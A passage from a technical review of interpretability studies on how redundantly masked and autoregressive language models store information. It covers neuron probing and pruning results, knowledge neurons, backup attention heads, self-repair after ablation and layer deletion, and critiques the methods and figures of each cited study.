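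Dalvi and colleagues also produced the often-cited result that 85% of neurons are redundant. They calculated the correlation $r$ between every pair of neurons, defined distance as $1 - |r|$, and grouped neurons that were close together. They then kept one random neuron from each group and trained a classifier on those. When they allowed distances of up to 0.7, they could discard 85% of BERT's neurons, and average accuracy over 11 tasks fell only from 88.3% to 88.2%.

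At the threshold distance of 0.7, two neurons have a correlation of 0.3, so one accounts for only 9% of the variation in the other. Neurons in the same group could therefore behave quite differently. The result shows that a classifier doesn't need most of the neurons, but it doesn't show that 85% of them are near-copies.

Averaged over all 11 tasks, BERT and XLNet both lose about 85% of their neurons. The 92% figure for XLNet makes it look more redundant because Dalvi and colleagues averaged its neuron counts over only the four word-level tasks, but BERT's over all 11. The next table shows the share of neurons discarded, recalculated from their results for each task, with the distance threshold converted to a correlation.

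| Correlation at the threshold | Word tasks, BERT | Word tasks, XLNet | Sentence tasks, BERT | Sentence tasks, XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 92% | 92% | 81% | 81% |
| 0.7 | 74% | 64% | 37% | 39% |
| 0.9 | 32% | 10% | 12% | 18% |

BERT and XLNet are equally redundant at the loosest threshold, but at the strictest, BERT has about three times as many near-copies as XLNet on the word tasks. This is the best evidence for the original claim in the paper, but XLNet has more near-copies on the sentence tasks. Many of the near-copies may be the same residual-stream coordinate in neighbouring layers. Dalvi and colleagues found that about 95% of groups, at a correlation of 0.7, contained neurons from the same or neighbouring layers, but this figure does not separate groups within one layer from groups that span neighbouring layers.

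The paper's other main figure, that at least 92% of neurons can be removed for any one task, comes from ranking neurons with a probe. Chunking required the most of BERT's neurons, 750 out of 9,984, so a classifier could do without the other 92.5%. Detecting duplicate questions on Quora required only 10. On average, a classifier needed 425 of BERT's neurons for a word task and 130 for a sentence task. For XLNet, the averages were 480 and 153.

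These minimal sets had to retain only 97% of the full performance. More importantly, Dalvi and colleagues count irrelevant neurons as redundant. For example, a neuron that tracks a word's position in the sentence can be removed when the task is to judge sentiment, even though it doesn't duplicate any sentiment information. To show that the discarded neurons hold copies of the relevant information, researchers would have to train a classifier on those neurons alone.

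### More neurons can mean less redundancy

*Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection* (2020) compares BERT with fastText, an older method that gives each word the same vector in every context. Across 36 languages, fastText needed fewer neurons than BERT to capture most of the information about grammatical properties such as case. Sajjad and colleagues report that fastText needed two neurons for any such property, while BERT needed up to 35 for the same performance.

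BERT's large minimal set suggests that each of its 35 neurons holds a small or noisy part of the information about the property, as in case B of the four-neuron example. It doesn't show that BERT is more redundant, because if each neuron held a full copy, one would be enough. BERT's vectors also have to encode context, which fastText's do not, so information about grammar may be mixed with other information in each neuron.

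The exact numbers also depend on the probe. This probe assumes that neurons' values follow a normal distribution. In several languages, its estimate of how much information the neurons carry about case began to fall as the researchers added neurons. True mutual information cannot fall this way, because adding a neuron never removes information.

### Fine-tuning can remove copies

The most direct probing test of redundancy is to train a probe on the lowest-ranked neurons. *How transfer learning impacts linguistic knowledge in deep NLP models?* (Durrani, Sajjad and Dalvi, 2021) measured how well a probe trained on the bottom 5% of neurons identified parts of speech, before and after the models were fine-tuned on six tasks. The study included RoBERTa as a second masked model. The training-set sizes in the table come from Dalvi and colleagues.

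| Fine-tuning task | Training examples | BERT | RoBERTa | XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 94.9% | 95.3% | 91.2% |
| RTE | 2,490 | 94.8% | 90.4% | 87.9% |
| MRPC | 3,668 | 94.6% | 91.9% | 78.8% |
| STS-B | 5,749 | 94.6% | 85.9% | 88.1% |
| SST-2 | 67,349 | 94.2% | 60.4% | 35.2% |
| QNLI | 104,743 | 94.6% | 84.3% | 10.3% |
| MNLI | 392,702 | 93.9% | 84.8% | 41.1% |

Before fine-tuning, the worst 5% of neurons in each model predicted part of speech nearly as accurately as the best 5%, which reached 96% to 97%. This is good evidence of redundancy, because the two sets have no neurons in common. Some of the redundancy is probably in word identity, since many words nearly always have the same part of speech. Dalvi and colleagues found that BERT's initial token vectors, which contain no context, were enough for 89.6% accuracy.

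After fine-tuning, the top 5% still reached about 95% in every model. The bottom 5% became much worse in XLNet but hardly changed in BERT. The training objective does not easily explain this difference, because RoBERTa, a masked model like BERT, lost far more than BERT on every task, and more than XLNet on STS-B. Two masked models can therefore differ greatly in how much redundancy they keep.

The layers changed in a similar way. In BERT, information about parts of speech and chunks mostly survived up to layer 9. In RoBERTa and XLNet, it began to decline around layer 5, and accuracy eventually fell by more than 35% in RoBERTa and more than 70% in XLNet. The remaining information was mainly in the lower layers, while the upper layers specialised in the new task.

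Durrani and colleagues suggest that BERT is stable because its neurons are more polysemantic and therefore more redundant. But neurons can be polysemantic without being redundant. Durrani and colleagues also suggest that linguistic information matters more for some tasks than others, which would explain why fine-tuning on RTE, MRPC and STS-B preserved it in the upper layers.

The amount of fine-tuning is a simpler explanation for this difference between tasks. RTE, MRPC and STS-B all have fewer than 6,000 training examples, while the other tasks have more than 67,000. Durrani and colleagues used identical settings throughout, so larger datasets probably meant more updates to the weights. The relationship is not perfect, since fine-tuning on MNLI, the largest dataset, did less damage than fine-tuning on SST-2 in RoBERTa or on QNLI in XLNet. Still, this explanation adds to the concern about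 the experiment by Haider and colleagues, who fine-tuned BERT and GPT-2 differently.

These experiments also measured grammatical information that the models were not fine-tuned to predict. Haider and colleagues instead removed the classes that their models had learned to predict. Fine-tuning could erase spare copies of a word's part of speech while creating new copies of a review's sentiment.

### Newer comparisons still lack a shared task

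Few probing comparisons include a model trained only from left to right. Sajjad and colleagues mention an older comparison of RoBERTa and GPT, in which the neurons most responsive to a concept were distributed differently in the two models. That difference alone does not show which model was more redundant.

Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Between the Layers*, trained probes on every layer of 25 models. The four autoregressive Transformers among them were GPT-2, GPT-Neo, Pythia and Qwen2.5, each with at most about 500 million parameters. Probes typically worked best 54% of the way up these models, compared with 73% for encoders such as BERT and RoBERTa.

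However, they tested the autoregressive Transformers only on multiple-choice questions and the masked encoders only on other tasks, and the choice of task can greatly affect the results. For models trained with standard masked prediction, a layer in the first third came within one percentage point of the best layer in 60% of text classification cases but only 3% of sentence similarity cases.

The corresponding figure for the autoregressive models is 77%, but this may overstate how often the information is available early and then persists. The figure is 100% for the half of these cases that used a "CLS" readout, and 54% for those that used the last token. GPT-2 has no [CLS] token. If Batra and colleagues used the first position instead, the causal mask would have hidden the rest of the question from it. Every layer would then have done about equally badly, so an early layer would always have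 been close to the best.

Even on a shared task, these results would show only where a concept is easiest to decode. A probe could decode the concept best from one layer and nearly as well from many others, or it could succeed at several layers that all depend on the same early computation.

### The neurons a probe finds may not matter most to the model

Sajjad and colleagues describe a study of translation models that compared neurons linked to linguistic concepts with neurons ranked without labels. The models' performance depended more on the second group, which mostly tracked word position, punctuation and conjunctions. A probe for parts of speech would have missed many of the neurons that most affected performance.

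Probes trained on stored hidden states also can't show whether BERT's extra near-copies on word tasks make it more robust than XLNet. The copies would help only if BERT's later layers could use one when another is missing, and those layers play no part in the probe's answer.

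## What happens when concept neurons or components are removed from both kinds of model?

Removing neurons or components does not consistently harm one kind of model more than the other. Haider and colleagues zeroed half of one layer and found that GPT-2 lost more accuracy than BERT. An earlier study pruned half of the neurons throughout smaller versions of both models and found the opposite. Researchers have found backups for stored facts in both kinds. A 2026 experiment that stripped down one feed-forward block at a time disturbed masked models less. These studies chose what to remove in very different ways, and that choice may matter as much as the training objective.

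### Pruning half of the neurons in DistilBERT and DistilGPT2

In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) studied DistilBERT and DistilGPT2, six-layer versions of BERT and GPT-2 with 66 and 82 million parameters. After fine-tuning both models to find names of people, places and organisations in news text, they ranked each model's 5,376 neurons (counting the initial token vectors as a layer) by how much their average values differed between place names and other words. This is the simple ranking that worked well for Antverg and Belinkov. They pruned the top half of the neurons by setting the weights to zero, then retrained the models for up to eight epochs (passes through the training data).

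The table shows F1 scores for all types of name, averaged over three runs. F1 combines precision, the share of marked names that are correct, with recall, the share of real names that the model finds.

| Stage | DistilBERT, place-name neurons | DistilGPT2, place-name neurons | DistilGPT2, random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before pruning | 0.937 | 0.434 | 0.443 |
| After pruning | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.219 |
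| 2 epochs of retraining | 0.915 | 0.454 | 0.330 |
| 4 epochs | 0.924 | 0.472 | 0.402 |
| 8 epochs | 0.928 | 0.507 | 0.453 |

DistilBERT lost 96% of its score and DistilGPT2 only 11%, but this difference is doubtful evidence that the autoregressive model is more redundant. As the last column shows, pruning random neurons hurt DistilGPT2 much more than pruning the neurons most associated with place names, so the ranking must have missed many of the neurons that the model relied on most. Lo and colleagues did not try random pruning on DistilBERT, so its collapse may also have had little to do with place names.

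DistilBERT seems to have lost the whole task. Its F1 on place names fell from 0.959 to 0.049, and its F1 on all names fell about as far, though it should still have found people if it had lost only the concept of a place. It found 15% of the names, and only 2% of what it marked as names was correct, so it must have been marking ordinary words throughout the text. When Lo and colleagues pruned the neurons for person names instead, its overall F1 fell just as far, to 0.037.

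DistilGPT2 also started from a much lower score, so its score had less room to fall when neurons were removed. Because of its causal mask, it has to label each word without seeing the words that follow, which makes names such as *Washington* hard to classify. The ranking may also have identified important neurons more reliably in DistilBERT, because the concept labels came from a dataset that other researchers had built from BERT's hidden states.

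The pruning may not have been equivalent in the two models, because Lo and colleagues do not specify which weights they set to zero. Each layer of DistilBERT ends with a LayerNorm that has its own scale and offset for every neuron, so zeroing both would erase the neuron's value completely. Each layer of DistilGPT2 ends by adding its output to the residual stream, so zeroing the weights that write to a neuron would remove only that layer's contribution and leave everything that earlier layers had written. If Lo and colleagues pruned the models this way, DistilBERT underwent a much harsher ablation.

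### Relearning is different from redundancy

DistilBERT regained about 98% of its lost score within two epochs, and DistilGPT2 passed its original score in the same time. This shows that both models can relearn the task quickly, but not that they had spare copies of the concept. Spare copies that the readout could use would have protected the score immediately after pruning. Two epochs are about 3,700 weight updates, all on text with labelled names, which gives a model plenty of opportunity to build a new representation.

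The recovery may still have drawn on information that survived. Lo and colleagues found that the neurons that took over the concept had often responded to something similar before retraining. One neuron in DistilBERT originally responded to words such as *Bronze* and *Egyptian*, and after retraining it also responded to *Maltese* and *Damascus*. Lo and colleagues call such neurons "primed" but caution that the relationship is not clear.

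Freezing the pruned model and training only a new readout could separate the two explanations. If the new readout found most of the names, the hidden states must still have contained the information. If it failed but full retraining succeeded, retraining had rebuilt the concept. For DistilGPT2, the test would also need an unpruned model with the same extra training for comparison. DistilGPT2's score rose from 0.434 to 0.507 despite the loss of half its neurons, so it had probably not finished learning the task when Lo and colleagues pruned it.

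After pruning and retraining, the concept returned in different layers. In DistilBERT, the top layer's share of the neurons most associated with place names fell from 22% before pruning to 9% after retraining, when layer 4 had the largest share, at 20%. Lo and colleagues report a similar shift in DistilGPT2, where the top layer's share fell from 26% to 8%. However, their table for random pruning shows the top layer's share in DistilGPT2 rising from 7% before pruning to 28% after retraining. The unpruned model should have nearly the same profile in both tables, so the columns of one table may be swapped. In the full GPT-2, for which they report no F1 scores, the top layer's share rose from 1% to 11%. The shift to earlier layers is clear in DistilBERT but not in the autoregressive models.

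### Knowledge neurons and the copies they miss

Other researchers have looked for neurons that store individual facts. *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021) introduced a method for finding them in BERT, using prompts with one missing word, such as "The capital of Canada is ___". In this work, a neuron is a unit inside the feed-forward block, of which BERT-base has 3,072 per layer. The method increases a neuron's value from zero to its actual value $\bar{w}$ and adds up the effect on $p$, the probability of the correct answer. In the form given by Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, the score is

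$$\text{Attr} = \bar{w}\int_0^1 \frac{\partial p(\gamma \bar{w})}{\partial w}\,d\gamma = p(\bar{w}) - p(0).$$

Their paper does not include the last step, but it follows if only this neuron changes. The survey *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023) describes a further filter, which keeps only neurons that score highly on a certain share of the prompts for a fact and usually leaves two to five. Suppressing these neurons lowers the model's confidence in the fact, and amplifying them raises it.

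This method is poor at detecting redundancy because a neuron's score is the drop in probability when that neuron alone is set to zero, so a neuron with a perfect backup scores zero. In the four-neuron example, all four neurons in case A would score zero, although each holds a full copy of the concept. In case B, where the neurons' evidence is added together, every neuron would have a positive score. A short list of knowledge neurons therefore doesn't mean that a fact is stored in only a few places.

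Chen, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons*, looked for backups by removing neurons in pairs. Using $D$ for the drop in the probability of the correct answer, they call neurons $a$ and $b$ degenerate if

$$D(\{a\}) \le T_{\text{low}}, \qquad D(\{b\}) \le T_{\text{low}}, \qquad D(\{a,b\}) > T_{\text{high}}.$$

Their two thresholds guarantee a positive interaction if $T_{\text{high}}$ is at least twice $T_{\text{low}}$. They use "degenerate", a term from biology, instead of "redundant" because each neuron may also help store other facts, so deleting it could still do harm.

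Chen and colleagues found degenerate neurons in BERT, GPT-2, a multilingual BERT and a multilingual GPT. Autoregressive models can therefore have backups for facts. But we cannot tell which kind of model has more, because the paper reports how the neurons are distributed across layers, not how many each model has. In multilingual BERT, they were mainly in the final layers. In multilingual GPT, they were in early, middle and final layers, which could mean that the same fact is stored at several depths or that different facts are stored at different depths.

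Counting the pairs would not have answered the question either, because a model with more copies of a fact could have fewer degenerate pairs. If a model holds four full copies, removing any two has no effect, so none of the pairs passes the test. The search also starts from neurons that score highly on their own, which tends to exclude neurons with perfect backups before the test begins.

Chen and colleagues also used the activation of degenerate neurons to distinguish true facts from false ones. In English, the F1 score was 0.541 for multilingual BERT and 0.433 for multilingual GPT; in Chinese, the scores were 0.654 and 0.669. These scores measure how well the neurons' activations track the truth of a statement, not how many copies of a fact each model holds. The paper's description suggests that the test had one false fact for every true one. On such a test, labelling every statement as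 true would score 0.667, higher than both English results.

### Larger groups of neurons in GPT-2

A follow-up by much of the same team, *Cracking Factual Knowledge* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2024), weakened the evidence from pairs. When they tested the earlier method on GPT-2, suppressing both members of its pairs lowered the probability of the correct answer by only 0.9% on average, far too little for the pairs to be the only places where GPT-2 stores the facts.

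Their new method allows groups of any size. It clusters knowledge neurons by the strength of the connections between them and keeps the groups that can each produce the answer without the others. The probability of the answer fell by 9.3% on average when the researchers suppressed only some of a fact's groups, and by 55.6% when they suppressed all of them. For facts with two groups, the drop was 7.9% with one group suppressed and 53% with both, an interaction of about 37 percentage points.

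This is good evidence that GPT-2 has working backups for some facts, contrary to what a simple version of the original claim would predict. However, the method selects groups because they can replace one another, so it doesn't show how common such backups are. Chen and colleagues tested only the autoregressive models GPT-2 and Llama 2 in this study, so we don't know whether BERT would show a stronger effect.

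### Removing knowledge neurons rarely changes the answer

Niu and colleagues question whether knowledge neurons store knowledge. They applied the knowledge-neuron method to grammar in BERT, using pairs such as *those horses* and the incorrect *that horses*. One neuron stood out for singular words and another for plural words. Suppressing the plural neuron lowered the probability of words such as *these*, *two* and *several* before plural nouns, but BERT still nearly always gave the correct form a higher probability than the incorrect one. Suppressing the neurons lowered accuracy by 2.0 to 5.2 percentage points in the four sets of sentences for which Niu and colleagues report it.

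This resembles case B, where removing one neuron reduces the model's confidence but other evidence keeps the answer correct. The neuron also did not match the grammatical concept exactly. Suppressing it made *scattered* less likely. That word more often comes before plurals, but it can also describe a singular noun, as in *scattered rioting*. Niu and colleagues conclude that the neurons track which words tend to occur together.

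Editing knowledge neurons is not very effective at changing facts. Niu and colleagues cite tests by other researchers in which these edits changed the model's answer as intended 22.5% and 47.9% of the time in T5-XL, on two datasets. In GPT-J, the figures were 11.3% and 1.7%. T5-XL learned to fill in hidden spans of text, while GPT-J learned to predict the next token, so one could argue that backups protected GPT-J better because of its training objective. But the models also differ in architecture and size, and the method may have been worse at finding the right neurons in GPT-J.

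A different editing method, ROME, changes the weights of a feed-forward block and has a much higher success rate on the edited prompt. Niu and colleagues used it to make GPT-2 XL recommend a lawyer for a *toothache*, but the model still recommended a dentist for *tooth pain*. After they changed the capital of Canada to Rome, it still continued "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada". So GPT-2 XL still has ways to produce closely related answers after one is edited. These are not strictly redundant copies, because they did not restore the original answer to the edited prompt. Each seems to depend on particular wording, and an ablation study that uses only one prompt per fact would miss them.

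### How much of a feed-forward block does a prediction need?

Bernas and colleagues tested both kinds of model without choosing a concept beforehand. They took the output of one feed-forward block at the position where the model makes a prediction, and split it into components with a gate on each:

$$\hat{f} = b + \sum_i z_i\,u_i\,v_i.$$

Here $v_i$ is a fixed direction, $u_i$ is its strength for the current text, $b$ is a constant and the gate $z_i$ is between 0 and 1. They replaced the block's output with $\hat{f}$, ran the rest of the model and adjusted the gates to minimise

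$$D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,\hat{p}) + \lambda\sum_i z_i.$$

The first term of this downstream objective, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the model's new probabilities $\hat{p}$ are from the original ones $p$. The second term penalises open gates. For comparison, they also fitted gates with a reconstruction objective, which replaces the first term with the squared difference between the block's original output and $\hat{f}$.

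The gates had to stay 73.0% open in total to reconstruct the block's output but only 6.6% open to preserve the model's predictions. At 6.6%, the block's output barely resembled the original, with an error of 0.959 on a scale where always using the mean output scores 1. The predictions were still preserved because the residual stream carries the outputs of every other block past the one being tested. The result therefore doesn't show that a model could keep only 6.6% of every block at once and still work.

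The medians for individual models are more informative than the overall figures. Relative KL in the table is the change in the model's predictions divided by its original loss.

| Model | Objective | Components | Open for reconstruction | Open for predictions | Relative KL | Accuracy lost, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | Autoregressive | 257 | 84.2% | 46.6% | 0.051 | 2.10 |
| Pythia-160M | Autoregressive | 385 | 75.2% | 22.9% | 0.040 | 1.63 |
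| Pythia-410M | Autoregressive | 513 | 64.9% | 10.1% | 0.020 | 0.80 |
| OLMo-1B | Autoregressive | 1,025 | 20.8% | 0.6% | 0.033 | 1.20 |
| EuroBERT-210M | Masked | 385 | 73.1% | 6.6% | 0.005 | 0.33 |
| EuroBERT-610M | Masked | 577 | 57.5% | 2.7% | 0.015 | 0.77 |
| ModernCamemBERT | Masked | 385 | 73.0% | 0.8% | 0.007 | 0.23 |

After removal, every masked model had a lower relative KL and lost less accuracy than every autoregressive model, although EuroBERT-610M and Pythia-410M lost almost the same amount of accuracy. The share of open gates does not distinguish the two kinds of model, since OLMo, which is autoregressive, has the smallest share of all.

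Some of the variation in how many gates stay open comes from the penalty, which is the same per component regardless of how many components a model has. The total penalty for keeping every gate open is four times as large for OLMo as for Pythia-70M, so larger models close more of them. Pythia-160M and EuroBERT-210M are a fairer comparison because both have 12 layers and 385 components. EuroBERT kept less than a third as many gates open as Pythia, yet its predictions changed only one-eighth as much.

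Even in this pair, the share depends on how Bernas and colleagues split the output. With singular value decomposition, EuroBERT needed 1.4% and Pythia 17.3%. With non-negative matrix factorisation, which does not let components cancel one another, EuroBERT needed 96.3% and Pythia 11.6%. EuroBERT's predictions changed less than Pythia's with all four methods the researchers tried, so the difference in damage is more dependable than the difference in share.

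This is some support for the idea that masked models tolerate removal better, but the two kinds of model did different tasks. The autoregressive models predicted the next token at the end of a text, while the masked models filled in a hidden token, usually with context on both sides. A feed-forward block at the hidden position might matter less because attention has already supplied most of the answer. ModernCamemBERT is also a French model, and only about 13% of the texts were in French, so its small losses are difficult to interpret.

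The effect of further training also did not divide the models by objective. At later checkpoints, the intervention tended to change predictions more in all four autoregressive models and in ModernCamemBERT, but less in EuroBERT-210M. Each model had only one training run, and the models differ in training data and tokenizer.

### When an intervention improves the prediction

The loss on the correct token went down in 8–16% of the interventions on masked models, but in only about 0–2% of those on autoregressive models. This could mean that masked models have more components they don't need, or even some that make their predictions worse.

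The smaller disturbance in masked models may be enough to explain the improvement. Each result is an average over up to 3,000 texts. A small change to the probabilities will help on some texts and hurt on others, so the average can show a slight improvement, while a large change will nearly always do harm overall. The loss can also fall if a model was too confident in wrong answers and the intervention spread its probability more evenly. Neither explanation requires the removed components to be copies, and removing a true spare copy should leave the loss unchanged.

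### What the closed gates might contain

When a small set of components preserves a prediction, the other components could be working copies of those in the set or useless to the model. The gates could look the same in both cases.

Swapping the gates, by replacing each $z_i$ with $1-z_i$, would help to tell the two situations apart. This would restore the removed components and remove the selected ones. If the predictions changed substantially, the restored components could not replace the selected ones. If they did not, the restored components might be copies, but the model might also be able to do without the whole block. The second possibility is realistic, since no gate was more than half open in 31% of the downstream masks in ModernCamemBERT. The swap is therefore informative only where removing the entire block does damage.

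Some components may also help with predictions that Bernas and colleagues did not measure, since they scored only one token per text. Wu and colleagues showed that autoregressive models sometimes compute information early for later tokens. Components that do this would look unnecessary at the last position of a text, because no tokens follow it. In a masked model, information at the hidden position can also help fill in other blanks, but this test had only one blank.

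### Why the results point in different directions

| Study | Masked models | Autoregressive models | Which were less affected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haider and colleagues | BERT | GPT-2 | Masked, on accuracy |
| Lo and colleagues | DistilBERT | DistilGPT2 | Autoregressive |
| Chen and colleagues, 2023 | Multilingual BERT, BERT | Multilingual GPT, GPT-2 | Not comparable |
| Fact edits cited by Niu and colleagues | T5-XL | GPT-J | Autoregressive |
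| Bernas and colleagues | EuroBERT, ModernCamemBERT | Pythia, OLMo | Masked |

The conflict between the results of Haider and colleagues and those of Lo and colleagues is the most informative, because both teams removed half of the neurons from closely related models. Haider and colleagues chose the neurons with the largest activations at one layer and position. Lo and colleagues chose those whose average activations differed most between place names and other words, across every layer. The method of choosing neurons is known to matter in GPT-2, where removing 30% did far less harm when Haider and colleagues ranked neurons by a probe's weights instead of by activation.

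GPT-2's fragility may therefore depend on whether an ablation removes its few neurons with very large activations. Ranking by activation removes them first. Random pruning removes about half of them, which could be why it hurt DistilGPT2 so much. A ranking based on place names could spare the ones that have nearly the same value for every word. If this is right, GPT-2 would look fragile or robust depending on the ranking, even if it stored the concept in the same way. Nobody has tested this on DistilGPT2, and it would not explain why DistilBERT collapsed.

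## What happens when attention heads or whole layers are removed?

Autoregressive models often keep most of their performance after losing several attention heads or a whole layer, partly because later components compensate for the loss. This self-repair is hard to reconcile with the idea that next-token training leaves few backups, although some of it comes from mechanisms that don't involve a second copy. Masked models can also lose layers with little loss in performance, and the masked diffusion model LLaDA tolerates the removal of many more layers than the autoregressive Qwen2.5. But Dream, which started from Qwen's weights and then switched to diffusion training, is about as fragile as Qwen, so the diffusion objective alone can't explain LLaDA's robustness.

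### Backup heads in GPT-2

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how the smallest GPT-2 completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is *Mary*, the name that appears only once. They measured the gap between the two names' logits, the scores that the softmax turns into probabilities. Over 100,000 such sentences, the right name's logit was 3.56 higher on average, and it was the higher of the two 99.3% of the time.

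In GPT-2, some heads detect that *John* appears twice, others pass this information on to the final position, and three "name movers" there attend to *Mary* and raise its logit. Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once by replacing their outputs with averages over similar sentences that contained three unrelated names. This reduced the logit gap by only 5%.

After the name mover heads were ablated, other heads contributed more to the answer. Wang and colleagues picked the eight with the most direct influence and called them backup name movers. Four had resembled name movers even before the ablation. Of the rest, two attended equally to both names and copied both, one mainly copied *John*, and one seemed to copy the subjects of clauses, so the backups were not identical to the heads they replaced. This redundancy covered only the final step of GPT-2's computation on this task,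 and the backups probably still relied on heads in earlier layers to find the repeated name.

Part of the recovery did not come from backups. Two other heads normally lower the logit of the name that the name movers raise, and without the name movers they have less to suppress. *Copy Suppression* (2023) measures how much of the repair each later head explains:

$$\text{share}_c = \frac{y_c - x_c}{\sum_i (y_i - x_i)},$$

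where $x_c$ and $y_c$ are the contributions of head $c$ to the logit gap before and after the ablation. A head that goes from −2 to −1 counts for as much as one that goes from 0 to 1. The two suppressing heads explained 39% of the repair.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes a backup head whose direct contribution rose from 0.07 to 0.21 after the name-mover heads were removed, while that of a random comparison head stayed near zero. In the intact model, the backup head already attended strongly to the correct name but had little effect on the answer.

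### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a much larger autoregressive model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts and removed the output of one attention layer at a time by replacing it with values from other prompts.

A layer's direct effect is how much its own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer while everything else stays fixed. Its total effect is how much that logit changes when the layer is removed and later layers can respond. If later layers depended on the missing output, the total effect should be at least as large as the direct effect. For most of the prompts and layers tested, it was smaller.

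When McGrath and colleagues removed an attention layer, later layers partly compensated in two ways. Later attention layers contributed more, as layer 20 did when layer 18 was removed on one prompt. They named this the Hydra effect. Late feed-forward blocks, which normally lower the top answer's logit, also lowered it less. At middle layers, where these responses were strongest, the two together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The feed-forward response became more important with depth, and at layer 23 of 32 it made up almost all of the compensation.

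A small model from the same paper shows why the two responses have different implications for redundancy. Suppose a component normally outputs $x = u$, and a later one responds to it with $f$, so the total is

$$y = x + f(x,u).$$

If the later component always cancels the first, then $f = -x$ and $y$ is always 0. If it acts as a backup, then $f = 0$ when $x = u$ and $f = u$ when $x$ is removed, so $y$ is always $u$. Removing $x$ doesn't change $y$ in either case, but the model has another way to produce $u$ only in the second.

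### Most repair is partial

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested single heads on ordinary text instead of one narrow task. They defined self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE},$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the ablated head's direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and removing it costs only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

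For many heads in the later layers of Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama, later components compensated when the head was removed. This self-repair was rarely complete, and it varied greatly from token to token, even for the same head. On some tokens it restored almost nothing, while on others it overcorrected and the model did better without the head.

Some of the repair came from the final LayerNorm. Removing a head usually shrinks the residual stream, so LayerNorm divides by a smaller number and everything that remains grows. If the divisor changes from $S$ to $S'$ and no later component responds, the logit changes by

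$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

Suppose a correct token has a logit of 10, of which a head contributes 0.5. If $S/S'$ is 1.02, removing the head lowers the logit to 9.5 and the rescaling raises it to 9.69, for a net drop of 0.31. Rushing and Nanda give a rough estimate that rescaling offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. The rescaling also depends on what replaces the head's output. On the tokens where one head in a small Pythia model contributed most, the divisor shrank 91% of the time when they replaced its output with values from other texts, and every time when they replaced it with zero.

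Rescaling involves no backup at all, since it only amplifies evidence that was already there. It can also amplify evidence for a wrong answer.

Individual neurons in the feed-forward blocks also compensated for removed heads. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.3. In Llama-7B, the single neuron that compensated most made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. Which neurons compensated most varied with the text. In a small Pythia model, no neuron was among the top ten on more than 16% of the tokens that Rushing and Nanda examined.

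Rushing and Nanda suggest that self-repair may be a side effect of how the layers work. Under their iterative inference hypothesis, the hidden state is a draft of the answer, and each layer corrects some of its remaining errors. If one head fails to make a correction, a later head can make it instead. Consistent with this, GPT-2's backup name movers also copy names in other kinds of text. When Rushing and Nanda added a head's output back into its own input, some heads also contributed less, as though the correction had already been made. However, later components don't seem to replace some basic heads, such as those that attend to the previous token. Redundancy may therefore be common in the final steps of a prediction but rare in the basic steps that later ones depend on.

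### A backup may be a brake coming off

Ablation compares a component's behaviour before and after a removal, so it cannot distinguish a backup that switches on from a component that always responds gradually. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) weakened a signal in steps to tell the two apart. They asked four autoregressive models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried slightly more than half of the answer. They then set those neurons to values between their normal ones and their values for the opposite kind of statement.

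The strength of the signal, $\lambda$, is 1 in the normal model, 0 at the midpoint and −1 when the signal is fully reversed. Ahmad and colleagues found that the contribution of a later component $r$ was close to a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda.$$

For example, with $\text{own}_r = 0.5$ and $\gamma_r = -1.5$, the component lowers the correct answer's score by 1 in the normal model and raises it by 0.5 when the signal is neutral. A researcher who measured only these two points might think a backup had switched on, although the component followed the same rule in both cases.

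Of the 81 later components that could respond, 68 had slopes clearly different from zero, and 52 of those were negative. Lines fitted to three values of $\lambda$ also predicted the results at two others fairly well. In GPT-2's name task, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach responded linearly, all with negative slopes.

The head from *Conditional Co-Ablation* could fit this account too. The rise from 0.07 to 0.21 could reflect either a steady negative slope or a switch, and two points are too few to distinguish them. The distinction matters for redundancy because a component that always opposes a signal can make the signal's removal less harmful without holding a second copy of the concept. However, Ahmad and colleagues studied only one main task and chose components whose weights linked them to words about truth and falsity, so other concepts may have more genuine backups.

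*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes an experiment on Pythia-410M that removed ten retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier in the text, one after another. With each removal, the backup response grew and suppression weakened, and by the tenth there was almost no suppression left to release. If much of a model's robustness comes from releasing suppression, its ablation curve should start out flat and become steeper once the suppression is gone. Tests that remove only one head would show only the flat part.

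The same work shows that backup heads need not respond directly to the missing heads. Blocking only the direct path from the retrieval heads to the backups did not increase the backups' contribution.

All of these self-repair studies used autoregressive models, and there seems to be no equivalent test of BERT. One reason may be that the method splits the final hidden state into a sum of contributions from each component, whereas BERT's repeated normalisation means that its final state is not a simple sum. The studies therefore show that autoregressive models can repair themselves, but not whether they do so more or less than masked models.

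### Deleting and swapping layers

Language models can keep most of their accuracy after losing a whole layer. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) either deleted one layer or swapped two neighbouring ones in four sizes of GPT-2 and four of Pythia. They report that the models kept 72% to 95% of their next-token prediction accuracy without retraining, and that models with more layers were more robust.

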